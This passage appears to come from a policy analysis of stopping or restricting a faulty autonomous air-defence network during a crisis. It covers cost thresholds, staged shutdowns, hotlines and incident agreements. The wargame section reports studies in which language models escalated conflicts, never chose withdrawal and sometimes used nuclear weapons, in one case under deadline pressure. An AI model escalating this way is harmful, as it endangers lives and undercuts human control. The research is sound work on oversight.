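The network could also provoke the rival without firing, by aiming a fire-control radar at a patrol aircraft. A pilot who detects the radar cannot tell whether a missile will follow, so the rival sends fighters to escort the next patrol. The network aims its radars at the fighters too. It now seems to the rival's commanders that the defender is preparing to shoot at more and more aircraft.

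The network's display may also mislead the side using it. The defending commander sees six threats rated high where there were two last week, moves aircraft to dispersed airfields and calls up reserves. The rival notices and does the same, which makes the display look accurate.

Stopping the network creates a capability gap, the loss of a military function while a system is restricted or switched off. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute. Crews would have ten minutes to react if the network detected the missile 150 kilometres away, but only three minutes if they relied on a single battery's radar that first detected it at 45 kilometres.

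The gap in radar coverage may invite an attack. The rival can detect that the radars have stopped transmitting, and may reconsider an attack it had ruled out because of the likely losses. Since the radars could return within hours, the rival's commanders would have a reason to hurry.

The rival could also mistake the silence for preparation for an attack. Air forces sometimes order their batteries to hold fire so that their bombers can pass overhead safely. From across the strait, a network stopped by a fault may look much like one holding fire for bombers, and a rival who expects bombers may attack the airfields first.

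### A threshold for stopping

A simple calculation lets the staff compare the two dangers. Let p be the probability that the odd behaviour is harmful, H the harm if it continues, and G the cost of the capability gap. Leaving the system running has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping it costs G whether or not the behaviour was harmful. Stopping is therefore better when

p > G / H

Only the ratio of G to H matters, so the units are arbitrary. With H at 100 and G at 2, which might suit peacetime, the staff should stop the network if they think the chance of harm is above 2%. If a crisis raises G to 40, the threshold rises to 40%.

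The staff can also restrict the system, for example by requiring an officer to approve every shot. Suppose that in the crisis this halves the harm but slows reactions, which adds a loss of 8. The expected loss is then 8 + 50p, compared with 100p for leaving the network running and 40 for a full stop. Restricting is better than leaving the network running when p is above 16%, and a full stop is better than restricting only when p is above 64%.

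| Chance that the behaviour is harmful | Leave it running | Restrict it | Stop it | Lowest cost in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10.5 | 40 | Leave it running |
| 15% | 15 | 15.5 | 40 | Leave it running, narrowly |
| 30% | 30 | 23 | 40 | Restrict it |
| 60% | 60 | 38 | 40 | Restrict it, narrowly |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 40 | Stop it |

A mistake about p can do a lot of harm. When anomalies are rare, even a monitor that catches 99% of them may be right in only one alarm in a hundred. An officer who mistakes the 99% for the probability of harm will stop the network at once, accepting a harm of 40 to avoid an expected harm of about 1. Even if a second check raises the share of real alarms to 15%, that is still slightly below the crisis threshold for restriction, and p is lower still because some real anomalies are harmless. Uncertainty about p does less damage than bias, because if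 the staff think p is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected harm of each option is the same as if p were 20%.

The formula also treats the decision as final, but the staff can often take a temporary step while they learn more. Suppose the standoff will last ten hours, all losses build up evenly, and replaying the episode on a copy of the software will show within an hour whether the behaviour is harmful. If p is 30%, restricting the network for all ten hours gives an expected loss of 23, and restricting it for only the first hour gives 2.3. After that hour, there is a 70% chance that the staff can return to normal with no further loss and a 30% chance that they must stop the network for the other nine hours, with a loss of 36. This adds an average of 10.8, for a total of 13.1, which is well below the expected loss from any single response. The advantage can disappear if the harm is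 one missile that the network might launch in the first few minutes.

G depends on how the rival reacts. A G of 40 could be the average of 10 if the rival misses the gap and 70 if the rival notices it. A rival who caused the odd behaviour in the hope of a shutdown will be watching for one, so G is closer to 70. The loss from restriction never exceeds 58 in this example, so a full stop would never be the best choice. Senator Gallego's warning that adversaries may provoke incidents is therefore also relevant to deciding whether to stop a system.

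The largest omission may be that a crisis raises H, the harm from a mistaken shot, as well as G, the harm from the gap. A missile fired by mistake during a standoff could start a war. If H is 1,000 instead of 100, restriction is best between 1.6% and 6.4%, and above that the staff should stop the network. A crisis can therefore justify more or less patience before stopping the network, depending on whether it adds more to G or to H. No public data establish either figure.

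### What wargames and simulations have found

Much of the evidence on how autonomous systems might affect a crisis comes from wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a game in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Stopping a system changes that setting, so if a rival has learned to read automatic mode as determination, a sudden return to manual control could look like weakness or a concession, whatever the real reason. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. A network left in automatic mode might therefore keep its radars pointed at planes that had turned back as a goodwill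 gesture.

The study was exploratory, and its observations come from one wargame. It shows that speed can cause escalation nobody wanted, but not how often that would happen.

Other researchers gave the decisions to language models, which can play far more games than people can. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. A follow-up, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), reported that simple changes a user could make greatly reduced escalation, so part of the earlier result came from how the experimenters set up the game.

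*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

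No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a time limit, but won six of eight with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The sample is small, but a military that tests a planning tool only in exercises without deadlines could miss such behaviour until a real crisis.

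The game also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate, as a government would if one of its patrol planes were hit.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. One explanation is that their training text contains much more reasoning about escalation than about calming a crisis. A reply to Payne in War on the Rocks suggests instead that escalation depends on the game's objectives. In its version, the models had no specified goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The reply covers only three cases, each run a few times, and acknowledges that these runs cannot show which explanation is right or which of the two changes made the difference. The dispute affects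 the remedy, because a military's staff can rewrite a tool's objectives in an afternoon but can't easily change what its model learned in training.

Comparisons between language models and people have had mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' and experts' responses agreed considerably overall, but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which leaves out the broad agreement.

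When Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, the simulated decisions did not change significantly. A commander who used those models to predict how a cautious or a reckless rival would react to a stopped radar network would probably get the same answer for both.

Simulated play is good for revealing chains of events that planners had not considered, and for showing whether a change such as a deadline alters behaviour, but it is a poor source of probabilities. None of the 42 sides in Payne's 21 games chose to withdraw. Even if all 42 were independent, by the rule of three the withdrawal rate with those same models and rules could still be as high as about 7%. Real leaders also have allies, voters and generals to answer to and, unlike human players in a wargame, they know that people will die.

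Rivera and Payne did not ask the players in their games whether to stop a faulty system. A military could test that question directly by showing players on the rival side a radar network that suddenly goes quiet, telling half of them over a hotline that the cause is a software fault, and counting how often each half attacks. If the message cut the attack rate from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 games with each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That many games would be hard to run with experts but easy to run with models, so it would make sense to use models to choose which versions are worth playing with people.

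### The case that autonomy steadies a crisis

Some analysts argue that autonomous and uncrewed systems make a crisis safer. A War on the Rocks article cites scenario exercises suggesting that uncrewed systems could add stability in full-blown crises, when agreements meant to build trust may fail.

Unmanned systems could help keep a crisis from escalating by putting fewer people at risk. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off. He said he had learned that the strike might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew.

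Automation can also give leaders more time to decide. If a network can shoot down the first missiles by itself, they can wait to find out who fired them and why. Without that defense, leaders who expect to lose their airfields in the first ten minutes have to decide within those ten minutes.

Critics reply that countries take more risks when a loss kills no one. Iran may have been more willing to fire because nobody was aboard, and a country may send a drone where it would never send a pilot. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, though they also found that replacing crewed systems may not make a country look less committed to an ally. The minutes that a defensive network saves are of little use if the network starts the fighting with a mistaken shot. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems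 on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene.

The two sides are partly discussing different machines. A surveillance drone that a rival shoots down gives both governments time to think, while a missile battery in automatic mode can kill people before anyone has had time to think. If autonomy does give leaders time, a shutdown takes that time away. The more a country relies on its network for this, the larger G becomes, and the more certain the staff must be before they stop it.

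### Preparing the stop in advance

Commanders can prepare in advance to make a stop less harmful. The most direct way is to keep a fallback force, such as crewed fighters on alert or batteries with older software that does not share the suspect model. In the crisis example, a fallback that cuts G from 40 to 20 lowers the threshold for a full stop from 64% to 24%, so the staff can act on much weaker evidence. To keep the fallback ready, crews must regularly practise defending the coast with the network switched off, and the country has to pay for aircraft that may never be needed.

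A staged stop also reduces the gap. The staff would first revoke the network's authority to fire without approval, because that removes the most serious danger and is hard for the rival to see. Next they would stop the network from pointing fire-control radars, which ends the provocation. They would keep the search radars on as long as possible, because these give warning of an attack and shutting them down is the change the rival is most likely to notice.

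If every stretch of coast is within range of at least two batteries, the staff can also stop six of the 12 batteries at a time. The six still running would have the same fault if all 12 use the same software. Staff also need to check each battery's mode at every stage, as the Patriot shootdown of the F-18 showed.

Officers can restrict a system quickly only if commanders have already delegated the authority to do so. Suppose a patrol plane comes within range every 15 minutes, and only a general in the capital, who takes 20 minutes to reach, may change the network's mode. At least one plane will fly past before the general can respond. Written orders could let any battery commander immediately require human approval, let the regional commander stop up to half the batteries, and reserve a full stop for the defence minister. The person nearest the fault could then act quickly, but a junior officer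 acting alone could not leave the whole coast undefended.

The orders must also cover a loss of communications. If a restriction expires unless a senior officer renews it, a cut cable that prevents the renewal will return a suspect network to automatic fire. But an enemy who triggers a restriction with no expiry can slow the batteries for days. For an air-defence network in a standoff, slower batteries are probably the better risk to accept, because officers can still approve shots.

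### Hotlines and incident agreements in 2026

Explaining a stop to the rival can make the stop less dangerous, but both sides need a trusted way to send such messages. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls such arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct less opaque and help them communicate. Unlike arms control treaties, they do not limit what either side may build.

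Treaties have become harder to agree on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The paper argues that the use of AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues, because concern about AI has already led to modest progress outside formal treaties.

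In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not mention the radars, satellites and analysis tools that would inform such a decision, so a warning system could raise a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 without either country violating the agreement.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to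 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but much about the channel was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not name who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. The planned talks would also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification.

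Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes. The difference matters for air defence, where a single automatic launch is a military decision but may not be a major operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

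A hotline also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The officers on both ends of a new hotline would need standing permission to reply to a fault report during a dispute, when political leaders are most inclined to refuse contact.

An agreement on conduct can prevent some incidents. The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing each other, which risked a collision or worse. The two countries agreed that their ships would keep clear of one another, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

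Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar accord for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would apply mainly at sea and in the air. It would aim to prevent accidental escalation and clarify how far a person had intended a machine's actions.

Part of the naval model transfers easily. Countries could agree on how far uncrewed ships keep from other vessels, and could ban them from pointing fire-control radars at aircraft outside a declared zone. The ban would address the fault in the example, because a rival could complain about the radar before anyone fired. Other parts need replacing because they assume a crew. In 1972, one captain could call another by radio, but an uncrewed ship has nobody on the bridge, so its owner would have to staff a contact point ashore. Outsiders also cannot see which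 mode a ship's software is in, and its owner could change the mode within seconds of declaring it.

The proposed agreement has attracted research but, so far as the public record shows, no signatures. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. After a workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. CNAS has since published *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, still lists the agreement as a proposal. By contrast, sixty countries have endorsed the broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy.

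### Convincing a rival that an attack was a malfunction

Suppose the network fires before anyone stops it and destroys a patrol plane. The defending government knows that the launch was an accident, but the rival does not. American and Chinese security experts in a dialogue that informs official talks have warned about the same problem in other settings. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported their warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, one government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked.

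Simply saying that the launch was a malfunction would do little to convince a rival, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the launch was a malfunction. A government would claim a malfunction 95% of the time if there had been one, and perhaps 90% of the time if there had not. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the rival's estimate only to 21%.

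An action that puts the defender at risk is more persuasive. Suppose the defending government also switches off the batteries facing the patrol route, where the rival can see it. It might do this 60% of the time after a real accident, but only 5% of the time after a deliberate attack, since an attacker would expect retaliation and want the batteries working. The rival's belief in an accident would then rise to about 76%. These figures are invented. The shutdown persuades the rival because it leaves a gap in the defender's capabilities, which is also why stopping is dangerous. Fallback forces in another sector help, because the government can then shut down these batteries without leaving the whole coast open.

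Logs could support the claim, but a rival will suspect forgery, and the logs would reveal how the network works. The defending government could reduce this suspicion by sending a neutral country a digital fingerprint of the logs every hour. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the logs. It reveals nothing useful about their contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. After an incident, inspectors from the neutral country could confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs, but not that they were accurate in the first place.

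Real cases suggest that the circumstances of an incident matter more than the explanation given for it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to admit the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested about the delay and asked for a joint inquiry but did not retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers. It helped that there was only one missile, with no warhead, and that the two countries were not in a standoff.

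Iran never accepted that the United States shot down Flight 655 by mistake during a fight with Iranian gunboats in 1988. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million but did not admit liability.

If rivals come to accept malfunction as an excuse, a government may be tempted to use it after a deliberate attack. An incidents agreement could limit this by making each country responsible for what its systems do, whatever the cause. After any launch, the country that owns the network would have to compensate the rival, hold an inquiry and pause automatic fire, so it would gain much less from a false claim of malfunction. The rival could also demand these measures instead of retaliating.
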